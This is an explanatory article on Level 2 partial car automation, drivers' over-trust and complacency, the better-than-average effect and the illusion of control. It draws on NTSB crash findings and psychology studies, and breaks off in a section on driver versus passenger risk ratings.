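# Drivers' sense of control and over-trust in partly automated cars

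## What does a partly automated car do, and what is left to the driver?

A partly automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act at any moment. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. It lies between ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, and a driverless taxi, which needs nobody at the wheel.

Partial automation is safe only if drivers judge both their own ability and the car's reasonably well, and there is reason to doubt that they do either. Most drivers rate themselves safer than average, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect, and they feel safer driving than being driven. Yet some drivers leave too much to a system that still needs their supervision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, has studied several crashes in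 which drivers did this. The earliest fatal one in the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* happened in Williston, Florida, in May 2016.

### One motorway trip

One example is the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running version 1.0 of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in full. Other cars and later versions will differ in detail, but how this one splits the work between car and driver is typical of Level 2.

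A partly automated car combines adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, with lane centring, which manages steering. The driver sets a cruising speed and a following distance. When the sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead, the cruise control eases off or brakes to keep that distance, then accelerates again once the lane clears. For lane centring, a camera at the top of the windscreen detects the painted lines, and the system steers to keep the car midway between them. A car using only one of these functions has driver assistance rather than partial automation.

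Ford's BlueCruise engages only if there are visible lane lines on both sides, the car is already centred between them, and the driver is looking ahead with a hand on the wheel. On most roads the driver must then keep their hands on the wheel, and a visual warning appears after 15 seconds without any force on it. On certain mapped highways with entry and exit ramps, which Ford calls Blue Zones, the driver may let go at speeds up to 80 mph. Blue Zones and their speed cap are part of the feature's operational design domain, the engineering term for the roads, speeds and conditions a feature is designed for. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the system returns to its hands-on mode, which has no road restriction and a cap of 113 mph.

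Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must still watch the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the first alert comes when the driver has looked away for five seconds without a break. At 70 mph, the car covers more than 150 metres in that time.

The trip now reaches roadworks, where the limit falls from 55 to 45 mph. Roadworks alone do not switch off hands-free mode, though a closed or narrowed lane usually does. The car continues at the speed the driver chose, unless the driver has turned on an optional form of cruise control that reads speed limits from signs and maps. Even with that option, the driver can set the car to cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit, and is still responsible for slowing down.

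A few miles on, the Ford is back at 70 mph and a broken-down car stands in the lane. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the Ford is travelling above 65 mph. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. That includes a car that broke down ten minutes ago, but not a lorry that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, because the sensors tracked the lorry while it was rolling. Ford's reason is that at long range the sensors can misidentify a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment as a stopped vehicle, and sudden braking for no cause is a hazard to surrounding traffic.

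A second safeguard, automatic emergency braking, applies the brakes when the driver fails to react. However, it needs a high degree of certainty from radar and camera combined, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of systems to reach that certainty when approaching a stationary car at high speed and at night. The driver can also turn emergency braking off for the journey, and BlueCruise will still run. The Ford may therefore hold its lane and speed until it reaches the obstacle, with no warning. Three people died in two collisions of this sort in early 2024.

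In this example, the feature was running inside its operational design domain, on a mapped highway at a permitted speed, when it encountered the broken-down car. A domain defines where a feature may run, but the feature can still encounter things there that it cannot handle. The owner's manual gives general warnings about adaptive cruise control but does not mention the 65 mph threshold, so a driver who read all of it would still not learn about one of the system's most dangerous limits.

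### The levels, and the line between Level 2 and Level 3

The term "Level 2" comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. The table follows the plain-language version in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from PAVE, a US public-education campaign.

| Level and SAE name | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat does | Example |
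|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers *or* controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers *and* controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly | Both at the same time |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, under limited conditions | Takes over when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
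| 4, High Driving Automation | Drives, under limited conditions | Never has to take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Drives under all conditions | Never has to take over | As Level 4, but everywhere |

The important difference between Levels 2 and 3 is who has to notice trouble. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, summarises Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" in its *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request. A Level 3 driver may therefore look away from the road, because the engineers have committed to building a system that recognises its limits and asks for help in time. They make no such commitment at Level 2, so a driver cannot assume from the absence of a warning that the system is coping.

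On a quiet stretch of motorway, the two levels feel the same. In both, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver's hands may be in their lap. The driver can't tell from the car's motion what the maker has promised the system will do.

A Level 4 car does not need a person as a backup, so a passenger can sleep. At Level 3, by contrast, the driver can watch a film but has to be fit to resume driving. But the Level 4 feature will operate only where and when certain conditions are met.

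The levels describe the roles of the driver and the system, not how capable the system is. A traffic jam chauffeur that copes only with slow queues is at Level 3 if the driver may stop watching the road, while a system that copes with city streets, roundabouts and motorways is at Level 2 if the driver must keep watching. The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can pass through Levels 0, 1 and 2 on a single journey. The driver cannot change the level by behaving differently. In SAE's example, someone who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

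A system can have a wide range and still be at a low level. On its German website, Tesla describes its best-known product as a system that will drive the car "almost anywhere", but under the driver's active supervision, which makes it Level 2. In the United States, Tesla sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for $99 a month. In Europe it has been called Tesla Assisted Driving since October 2026, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. The German transport ministry had called the old name misleading, because the driver has to pay attention throughout and remains fully responsible. Moon (2026), in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*, linked the change to Tesla's efforts to win approval in more countries. EU member states may vote on approval on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from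 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. Ford uses the name BlueCruise for both its hands-on and its hands-free modes. The hands-free mode requires a subscription, but an owner without one still has adaptive cruise control and lane centring, with hands on the wheel.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Researchers developed terms for how people deal with automation well before ordinary cars could steer themselves. Many of these terms came from work on aircraft cockpits and industrial plants, and most go back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004).

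*Trust* is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the belief-based feeling that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A driver trusts lane centring if they expect it to hold the next bend at 70 mph, knowing that a mistake would put the car into the barrier. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as taking both hands off the wheel in that bend. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but workload, effort, lack of time and self-confidence also affect whether they do. A driver who trusts the system may leave it off because the exit is a mile away, and one who doubts it may rely on it anyway because the phone is ringing. Researchers therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to measure reliance, or a camera that records where drivers look to measure trust.

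*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *Over-trust* is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, as when the Ford driver expects the car to brake for that broken-down vehicle at 70 mph. Distrust is the opposite error, such as expecting lane centring to wander on a straight, freshly painted road. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A driver may adjust their trust in each function as its abilities change from moment to moment, or trust the whole system equally at all times. A driver who has watched adaptive cruise control handle hundreds of slowing vehicles may trust it about the right amount for the trip as a whole, but far too much for the few seconds in which a stationary car comes into view.

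Parasuraman and Riley use *misuse* to mean over-reliance, or depending on automation more than its abilities justify, and they connect it with failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Reading messages while BlueCruise steers is a failure of monitoring, while keeping to the set speed through roadworks because no alarm has sounded is a biased decision. Lee and See stress that people often misuse automation inadvertently, by breaking a design assumption they didn't know about. The unmentioned 65 mph threshold is an assumption of this kind.

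*Disuse* is the rejection of automation that would help, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. An example is a driver turning off emergency braking after it has braked hard for an overhead sign. They argue that designers cause disuse when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real danger is. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and the sensors misread one in a hundred of them. The car will brake ten times unnecessarily for each time it brakes for a real obstacle, and many owners will switch the feature off. Ford's threshold avoids this by excluding stationary vehicles at high speed. That makes the system more pleasant to use and easier to leave on, but it also makes misuse more dangerous.

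Parasuraman and Riley used a fourth term, *abuse*, for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the person to do whatever the machine does not. The driver's job at Level 2 arguably fits this description. The driver has to watch for hours for a rare fault in a system that nearly always works, which nobody would choose when designing a task for people.

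*Complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated system that usually works. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A complacent driver might be a commuter who, after six uneventful months with lane centring, hardly looks up between junctions. Other demands on attention seem to matter a good deal. In the laboratory studies that Lee and See review, people caught almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but missed more when they also had other tasks and the automation was very reliable.

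### The puzzle

Self-confidence is one of the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, but the research appears to link high self-confidence with less reliance on automation rather than with over-trust. Lee and See describe work by Lee and Moray (1994) on operators in process control. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the automatic controller tended to keep manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to prefer the automation. In another experiment, by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the system's performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good.

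The NTSB found that drivers relied too much on the automation in both of the 2024 Ford crashes. The better-than-average effect would lead us to expect the opposite mistake. If motorists are like the study participants and think they drive better than others, they should be slow to hand over control, and their typical mistake should be using the automation too little.

Some drivers who think they are better than most others may still let the car drive and stop watching the road. Lee and Moray found that trust and self-confidence were independent of each other, so a driver can have plenty of both. In their results, the combination of high self-confidence and low trust favoured manual control. Possibly, though, the drivers who rate themselves highly and those who stop watching the road are mostly different people, since a survey of self-rated skill and a crash investigation do not follow the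 same individuals.

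## Do most drivers think they are safer than average, and can they be right?

Most drivers think they are safer than average, and whether they can be right depends on the kind of average. A large majority can have fewer crashes than the mean, because a few drivers have several crashes each and raise the mean. But no more than half can be safer than the median driver, the one in the middle when all drivers are ranked by safety. In the best-known surveys, drivers compared themselves with the median.

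### The surveys

The finding goes back to *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?* (Svenson, 1981). Svenson questioned 161 people, 80 in Sweden and 81 in the United States. Each person rated either their safety or their skill, so there were four groups of about 40. Svenson told them that one person in the room was the least safe driver and another the safest, acknowledged that they could hardly know how the others drove, and asked them to estimate their own position as accurately as they could. They answered by picking a tenth of the group, from the bottom 10% to the top 10%.

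When rating their safety, 77% of the Swedes and 88% of the Americans put themselves above the median. For skill, 69% of the Swedes and 93% of the Americans did. Half of the Americans who rated their safety put themselves among the safest 20%. They were comparing themselves with the people in the room, so they could not all have been right, even if the sample contained unusually good drivers.

Svenson's groups of 40 were small, and about four decades passed before anyone closely repeated the study on a large scale. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,203 US drivers online and registered their method and analysis before collecting the data. Everyone answered both questions, comparing themselves with drivers in their own state. Svenson's scale had no option for drivers who felt exactly average, so for each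 question the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three scales.

| Answer scale | Rated themselves safer than average | Rated themselves more skilled than average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten percentile bands, as in Svenson | 93% | 91% |
| Percentile bands with an added "50% (average)" | 91% | 78% |
| Seven points, from "far below average" to "far above average" | 81% | 75% |

The difference between 91% and 78% is almost entirely due to people who chose "50% (average)" once they had the option. For skill, about 15% chose it, and only 7% put themselves below the midpoint. On both percentile scales, half of the participants placed themselves in roughly the top 30% for safety, and half did so for skill.

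Online volunteers are not a random sample of American drivers, and they may really be somewhat safer than other drivers in their state. But they would have to be extraordinarily safe for nine in ten of them to be safer than their state's median driver. They also weren't paid for accuracy, so some may have given the answer that felt good. Still, the result held on all three scales, and it matches Svenson's, which came from a different period and a different kind of sample.

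### The mean driver and the middle driver

Elvik (2013) argues in *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* that most drivers can be safer than average, because over one to three years most have no crash and a few have several. Writers on road safety have often treated these surveys as proof of a logical impossibility, but that would be true only if drivers' crash numbers were spread evenly around the mean, as in a bell curve.

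A clean record doesn't prove that someone drives safely, since they may have been lucky. Elvik therefore estimated how many crashes drivers with a given record should expect in the long run. The formula needs the mean number of crashes per driver, *m*, the variance, *s*² (a measure of how widely the numbers spread), and the driver's own record, *x*:

expected crashes = (*m*/*s*²) × *m* + (1 − *m*/*s*²) × *x*

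This is a weighted average of the population's mean and the driver's record. If all drivers were equally risky and crashes happened purely by chance, the variance would equal the mean, so *m*/*s*² would be 1 and the driver's record would carry no weight. The further the variance exceeds the mean, the more drivers differ in underlying risk and the more weight the record gets.

In an imaginary group of 100 drivers, 80 have no crash over three years, 15 have one and 5 have three. They have 30 crashes in total, so the mean is 0.30 per driver. The mean of the squared crash counts is (15 × 1 + 5 × 9)/100 = 0.60, and subtracting the square of the mean, 0.09, gives a variance of 0.51. The ratio of mean to variance, *m*/*s*², is therefore about 0.59.

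| Crashes on record | Number of drivers | Expected crashes in the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.41 |

Eighty of the hundred drivers have an expected number below the mean of 0.30. All eighty would be right to call themselves safer than average in this sense.

Real drivers' crash records are close to what the formula predicts. In a fuller Norwegian version of the paper, *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?* (2013), Elvik examined the records of nearly 30,000 Connecticut drivers from the 1930s. In the first three years, 89% had no crash, and the mean was 0.126 crashes per driver. The formula predicts that those crash-free drivers would average 0.110 crashes over the next three years, and they averaged 0.101. Part of the gap arose because crashes became rarer for everyone. Across the data sets in the journal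 article, between about 70% and 90% of drivers were safer than the mean. In most of the data sets, however, this majority was only 10 to 20% safer than the mean.

A majority of drivers still can't be safer than the median driver. If the hundred imaginary drivers are sorted by expected crashes, the middle one is among the 80 with a clean record, who each have 0.18 expected crashes. On this evidence nobody is safer than the middle driver, because the other 20 are worse. Better evidence, such as a log of near misses, would distinguish between the 80, but it would show at most 50 drivers to be safer than the middle driver. A few very bad drivers can raise the mean a lot but not the median, because the median depends only on the drivers' order.

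Elvik's objection is therefore strong against surveys that ask people to compare themselves with "the average driver", which can refer to the mean or the median. Koppel and colleagues' seven-point scale makes this comparison, and the 81% who rated themselves safer than average on it fall within Elvik's range. The objection doesn't justify the answers on the percentile scales, which ask for a position in the ranking. Some respondents may have had the mean in mind anyway, but if that were the main reason for the high ratings, the share of drivers claiming to be safer than average should have been highest on the seven-point scale, and it was lowest there.

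### Can most drivers reasonably think they are above the median?

A second defence of drivers applies even when "average" means the median. More than half of drivers can have good reason to think they are probably in the safer half, even though at most half can be. The economists Benoît and Dubra made this argument in *Overconfidence?* (2007) and published a revised version as *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011).

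Their example has equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skilled drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero. At first nobody knows their own skill level. After one period, 60% of all drivers have had no accident. Of those, five in nine are high-skilled, three in nine are medium and one in nine is low. Drivers without an accident should therefore conclude that they are more likely than not in the top third. So 60% of the population rate themselves above average without any mistake in reasoning. The 40% who did have an accident should think it twice as likely that they are low-skilled as medium. Averaged across all drivers, these beliefs match the true share of one third at each skill level.

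The accident rates are absurdly high, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Benoît and Dubra prove that any share of drivers below 100% could rationally place themselves above the median. They can, however, rule out too many drivers claiming a place near the top. Suppose drivers claim to be in the top 30% only if they think they have at least an even chance of being there. If their beliefs are right on average, at least half of those who make the claim must be in the top 30%. Only 30% of drivers can be, so no more than 60% can reasonably make the claim. By the same reasoning, no more than 40% can reasonably claim to be in the top 20%.

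Svenson's Swedish answers stay within these limits, but the American answers exceed them, with 46% putting themselves in the top 20% for skill and half doing so for safety. In Koppel and colleagues' replication, 71% of participants put themselves in the top 30% for safety on Svenson's original scale and 61% did so for skill, compared with a limit of 60%. With the midpoint added, the shares were 69% and 52%. Honest guesswork could therefore nearly account for the skill ratings, but the safety ratings look too high.

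That conclusion depends on what people mean by their answers. Benoît and Dubra show that any pattern of answers could be rational if people report the average of all the positions they think possible, rather than one they have an even chance of reaching. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, avoided this problem by having people bet. In one experiment, 129 people chose whether to try to win $10 by scoring well enough on an easy quiz, compared with earlier test-takers, or by drawing the right poker chip from a bag with known odds. Too many chose the quiz for the choices to be rational, although not every test the researchers ran showed this. The quiz consisted of logic and maths puzzles, so the result is evidence that people can overrate their rank, but only indirect evidence about drivers.

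### Why drivers rate themselves so highly

Drivers who rate themselves above average appear to have a high opinion of themselves rather than a low opinion of other motorists. *A Survey on Overconfidence, Insurance and Self-Assessment Training Programs* (Sandroni and Squintani, 2004) describes an experiment by McKenna and colleagues (1991) in which drivers rated themselves and the average driver on separate scales. They put the average driver above the middle of the scale and themselves higher still. *Cross-cultural differences in driver self-assessment* (Sivak, Soler and Trankle, 1989) reports a survey of 60 drivers each in the United States, Spain and West Germany. In all three countries, drivers rated the skills of most other drivers as about neutral and their own as better.

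Psychologists often attribute drivers' high view of themselves to self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. Koppel and colleagues cite research in which college students rated a trait as more characteristic of themselves the more desirable it was, especially if they could control it. Driving well is desirable and largely under the driver's control. In *Comparative perceptions of driver ability*, McCormick, Walkey and Green (1986) asked 178 drivers to rate themselves, an average driver and "a very good driver" on scales such as foolish to wise and dangerous to safe. Up to 80% rated themselves above average, but they put themselves below the very good driver.

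Benoît and Dubra note that people tend to rank themselves above average at easy tasks and below average at difficult ones. Self-enhancement also does not easily explain this pattern, because someone who simply wanted to feel superior would presumably claim to be above average at both. Everyday driving is easy for most adults who have done it for years, in that nearly every trip ends without incident, so drivers who judge themselves by how well things usually go will rate themselves highly.

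Drivers may also disagree about what good driving is. One may take pride in leaving a long gap and another in merging briskly without holding anyone up, so each is better by their own standard. Crash statistics don't settle such disagreements either. Elvik quotes figures for drivers aged 26 to 40, in which those who drove about 1,300 km a year had 72 crashes per million kilometres and those who drove about 25,500 km had 6. But the low-mileage drivers could expect 0.09 crashes a year and the high-mileage drivers 0.15, so either group could call itself safer. Benoît and Dubra cite evidence that the better-than-average effect shrinks when people can measure a trait objectively, as this explanation predicts. Differing standards can't explain errors about plain quantities such as speed, though. In a study that Sandroni and Squintani describe, Walton and McKeown (2001) compared the speeds that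 113 drivers reported with their actual speeds, and again found overconfidence.

Drivers also get poor feedback on how safe they are. If crashes occur independently, a driver who can expect 0.1 crashes in three years has a 90% chance of a clean record, and a driver with twice that risk has an 82% chance. Neither learns much from three years without a crash. Near misses ought to be more informative because they are more common, but Sandroni and Squintani cite an estimate that drivers forget 80% of them within two weeks. Drivers also forget nearly a third of their accidents each year.

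Feedback may also mislead beginners about which skills they have. According to studies in the same review, novices quickly learn to handle the car and take this as a sign that they are highly skilled, when they are still poor at spotting hazards. Experience doesn't seem to correct the problem. Koppel and colleagues found that self-ratings rose with age and years of driving. In Australian data, confidence kept rising until about age 40, well after the first five to seven years of driving, when most researchers think drivers do most of their learning.

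These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the surveys how much each contributes. Poor feedback is probably the main reason the error persists, since people who want to think well of themselves can do so more easily when nothing contradicts them. Drivers may also have an illusion of control, meaning that they overestimate how much avoiding a crash depends on their own actions.

### Self-ratings compared with actual driving

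A survey can show that some drivers in a group must have rated themselves wrongly, but not which ones. To find that out, researchers have to measure how the same people drive. *Is safety in the eye of the beholder?* (2022), a systematic review, found few studies that compared people's accounts of their behaviour on the road with other people's accounts. It describes overestimating one's own abilities as the predominant pattern in this kind of research.

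*How accurately do drivers evaluate their own driving behavior?* (Amado, Arıkan and colleagues, 2014) compared drivers' ratings of their own driving with those of an expert who observed them on the road. Of the drivers, 94.8% rated their performance higher than the expert did. The expert may just have been a strict marker, but strictness alone would not affect the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which was only low to moderate. Drivers' opinions of their own driving are therefore a poor guide to which of them drive well.

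Amado and colleagues also report that over-rating was larger among drivers who made more errors and violations and among those the expert judged unsafe. Some of this difference is arithmetic, so it doesn't necessarily mean that bad drivers are especially blind to their faults. If every driver gave themselves eight out of ten, those the expert marked lowest would show the largest gap, even though they all had the same opinion of themselves. The same caution applies to *Overestimation of on-road driving performance is associated with reduced driving safety*, a study of 59 healthy older drivers in which those who overrated their performance drove less safely.

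Elvik complained that no study asking drivers how safe they are had also collected their accident records, but at least one had. Marottoli and Richardson (1998), in *Confidence in, and self-rating of, driving ability among older drivers*, studied active drivers aged 77 and over in New Haven, Connecticut, using a road test and their history of accidents and violations. All the drivers rated themselves average or better for their age, and most chose better. Their ratings were not related to their road test results or their history. People who drove more often and further did rate themselves more highly, so the ratings may have reflected how much they drove rather than how well. However, because nobody chose below average, the ratings varied so little that a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

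This research over-represents older people, probably because doctors and licensing authorities worry about them, and its findings may not apply to drivers of 35. But Sandroni and Squintani report a similar result from Groeger and Grande (1996), who had a driving instructor assess over 100 experienced British drivers and found that they overrated themselves. The evidence on learners is more mixed. A British study of 805 learners found overconfidence, but when studies in Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands compared candidates' self-assessments with examiners' assessments, a sizeable share of candidates, up to about half, judged themselves realistically. Learners have an instructor who points out their mistakes every week, and most drivers never get that feedback again.

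### Racing drivers, and the difference between skill and safety

Drivers who judge their skill accurately may still misjudge how safe they are. Evans's *Driver Behavior* (1991) quotes an editor of the American magazine *Road & Track*, who wrote in 1972 that "the licensed racer is far safer than ordinary chaps". At the time, the US road-safety regulator was seriously considering a "Master Driver's License", which would have given privileges to people with proven high skill.

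Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, tested the idea by comparing the public-road records of drivers who held the Sports Car Club of America's national competition licence in Florida, New York and Texas with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. Heesch and Ng (2017), in *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, report that the study covered 447 racers and 1,053 comparison drivers. The racers had more crashes per driver in all three states, though the difference was statistically significant only in Florida and New York. They also had significantly more speeding offences in all three states.

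Racers also drove more, which would produce more crashes even if they drove no worse. Williams and O'Neill had only limited mileage data, from New York, and found that mileage didn't account for all of the difference. The two main possible explanations for the rest are that racers use their extra skill to drive more aggressively and that people who like risk take up racing. Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, accepts that the study can't distinguish the two. Telling them apart is even harder because most of the crashes and offences occurred before 1971, the year of the licence list. The study still shows that a group selected for high skill can have a worse record than ordinary drivers, which refutes the editor's claim.

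Evans explains this by distinguishing performance, which is what a driver can do, from behaviour, which is what the driver actually does. In ordinary driving, people choose how difficult to make the task, so someone who becomes better at controlling the car can use the improvement as a margin of safety, or to drive faster or overtake more tightly. Drivers who can't choose the difficulty should benefit more from skill. Evans cites a study of Helsinki bus and tram drivers, who worked to fixed schedules and routes, in which crash rates were strongly correlated with scores on performance tests. A similar study of British bus drivers found no significant effect, so support for this part of the argument is uneven. Training provides another check on the argument, and Heesch and Ng conclude from earlier reviews that courses teaching licensed drivers technical skills don't improve their safety on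 the road and may even harm it.

Drivers tend to conflate skill with safety. In Koppel and colleagues' survey, people who rated their skill highly usually rated their safety highly too, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Evans also lists talking on a phone among the things a driver might use extra skill to do. Drivers with a high opinion of their own driving might therefore rely too much on partial automation, since those who feel sure of catching any mistake the car makes may be more willing to look away from the road. None of these studies involved a car that could steer itself, so this remains a guess.

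## Why does driving feel safer than being driven?

Driving feels safer than being driven partly because the driver can respond to danger and the passenger can't. Psychologists often add that drivers have an illusion of control, meaning that they overestimate how much their own actions matter. In several studies, people expected fewer crashes or accepted higher speeds when they were driving or imagined that they were. It is harder to show that they are mistaken, because drivers do control the car, and in one experiment people who controlled the speed were more cautious than passengers.

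### Lottery tickets and a dial that did nothing

The idea of an illusion of control comes from Langer's experiments on games of chance, reported in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). Langer defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". In the best-known experiment, described in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021), office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Twenty-seven chose their ticket, and the experimenter handed tickets to the other 26. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

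In another experiment, people learned their three lottery numbers either over several days or all at once. They could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Langer concluded that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features of a skilled activity, namely choice, involvement, competition and familiarity. An ordinary trip gives a driver at least three of these but may give a passenger only familiarity.

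Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of choice. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with over 10,000 people. In the last one, $1 was placed at random in one of three boxes, and people estimated each box's chance of winning. If choosing creates an illusion of control, people who had picked a box should have been more likely to give the boxes unequal chances. But 19% of them did, compared with 36% of people who received a box at random. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the experiment with 3,064 people and found almost no difference, with about 22% of each group giving unequal chances. Clark and Wohl also point out that Langer's ticket holders may have asked for more money because they felt attached to their ticket or feared regretting the sale, not because they thought it more likely to win.

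A related finding has held up better. In *Heads I win, tails it's chance* (Langer and Roth, 1975), people who guessed coin tosses correctly early in a sequence came to think they were good at predicting them. Eben and colleagues (2022) reproduced this online, though the effect was smaller than they expected. Most drivers also start with a long run of trips without a crash, which may lead them to overrate their skill in the same way.

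Believing that one has control can reduce fear even when the danger stays the same. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who were told they could lower the carbon dioxide with a dial had milder symptoms, even though the dial did nothing. Steering gives a driver real control, but it may still increase their feeling of safety more than their actual safety.

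### General optimism or a belief in control?

Drivers might feel safe at the wheel simply because they expect to be lucky in general. People tend to think that misfortunes such as illness, crime and car accidents are less likely to happen to them than to others, a tendency psychologists call the optimism bias. McKenna (1993) realised that asking people about being a passenger could separate general optimism from a belief in control. A general optimist should expect to avoid crashes both as a driver and as a passenger, whereas someone whose confidence depends on control should expect to avoid them only when driving.

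*Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors* (Doğan, 2006) describes a test in which McKenna asked one group how likely they were to have an accident when driving and another how likely they were to have one as a passenger.

| | Expected crash risk as a driver | Expected crash risk as a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| If people are optimistic in general | Below average | Below average |
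| If their optimism depends on control | Below average | About average |
| What McKenna found | Below average | About average |

The answers in McKenna's test matched the illusion of control, and McKenna found no evidence of general optimism. But the better-than-average effect would produce the same answers, because people who think they drive better than most should expect fewer crashes when they drive and an average number when an average driver takes over. The test therefore counts against a general belief that "it won't happen to me", but we can't tell from it whether people feel safer because they have control or because they think they drive well.

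If confidence depends on control, people should also be more optimistic about crashes that a driver can do something to prevent. DeJoy (1989), in *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception*, asked college-age drivers to compare their own risk of various accidents with their peers' and to rate the accidents on several characteristics, including how controllable they were. Perceived controllability strongly predicted optimism, and more experienced drivers were more optimistic.

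McKenna similarly compared crashes on a sharp bend, which the driver can largely control, with crashes after a tyre blowout. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, caution that such events may also differ in how common or severe they are, so control may not explain the difference in people's answers. They cite an analysis of 21 studies of many kinds of risk, which found a correlation of 0.49 between perceived control and optimism. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, found the same link across 27 samples, though its strength varied with nationality and with how researchers measured optimism. A correlation can't establish which belief comes first, because people may call an accident controllable when they already feel safe from it.

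Control is also probably not the only source of optimism. Doğan describes a study by Harris and Middleton (1994) in which people thought misfortunes were least likely to happen to themselves, more likely to happen to an acquaintance, and most likely to happen to a typical student. But they didn't think any of the three had more control than the others.

Doğan objected that McKenna's comparison was almost certain to find a difference, because a driver has nearly full control and a passenger has almost none. Doğan instead asked roughly 300 Turkish drivers to rate how risky driving errors and violations were, such as following too closely, first as the driver and then as the front-seat passenger. The driver and passenger are in the same car and mostly face the same risk, so the ratings ought to match. Drivers rated the risk lower when they imagined driving, but only by 0.16 points on average.

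The size of this gap was unrelated to how highly people rated their own driving skill. This suggests people don't feel safer at the wheel merely because they think they drive well, although a relationship would be hard to detect with such a small gap. Drivers with a larger gap reported slightly more accidents, but the correlation of 0.16 is too weak to predict much about any individual driver, and it doesn't show that feeling in control caused the accidents.

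### Do people take more risks when they feel in control?

In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed 96 drivers the same video footage, filmed from the driver's viewpoint. Half imagined they were driving, and half imagined they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose speeds 9.97 km/h above the speed in the footage, compared with 6.32 km/h for those who imagined being passengers. The two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they would follow another car, what gaps in traffic they would accept, or when they would overtake.

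Nobody in the experiment controlled a car, so real differences in control can't explain the extra 3.65 km/h. Horswill and McKenna suggest that participants who imagined driving were comfortable with more risk because they felt in control. But they may have given the speed they usually drive at, while those who imagined being passengers gave the speed they would want from someone whose driving they didn't know. The difference could also be due to chance. With four independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 19% probability that at least one will show a significant difference even if imagining control has no effect.

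Some people also want control more than others. In another video experiment, *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour* (Hammond and Horswill, 2001) compared drivers who scored high and low on a questionnaire about desire for control. High scorers chose faster speeds and were willing to pull out into smaller gaps. However, wanting control is different from believing one has it, and people who want it may differ from others in other ways, such as how much they enjoy speed.

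### Drivers and passengers in real cars

*The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (Starkey and Charlton, 2020) compared drivers and passengers on a 180 km route in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove it, ten rode as passengers while a research assistant drove, and fourteen watched video clips of the same roads in a laboratory. At 13 places, a tone prompted them to rate the risk from 1 (completely at ease) to 10 (in immediate danger of a serious accident).

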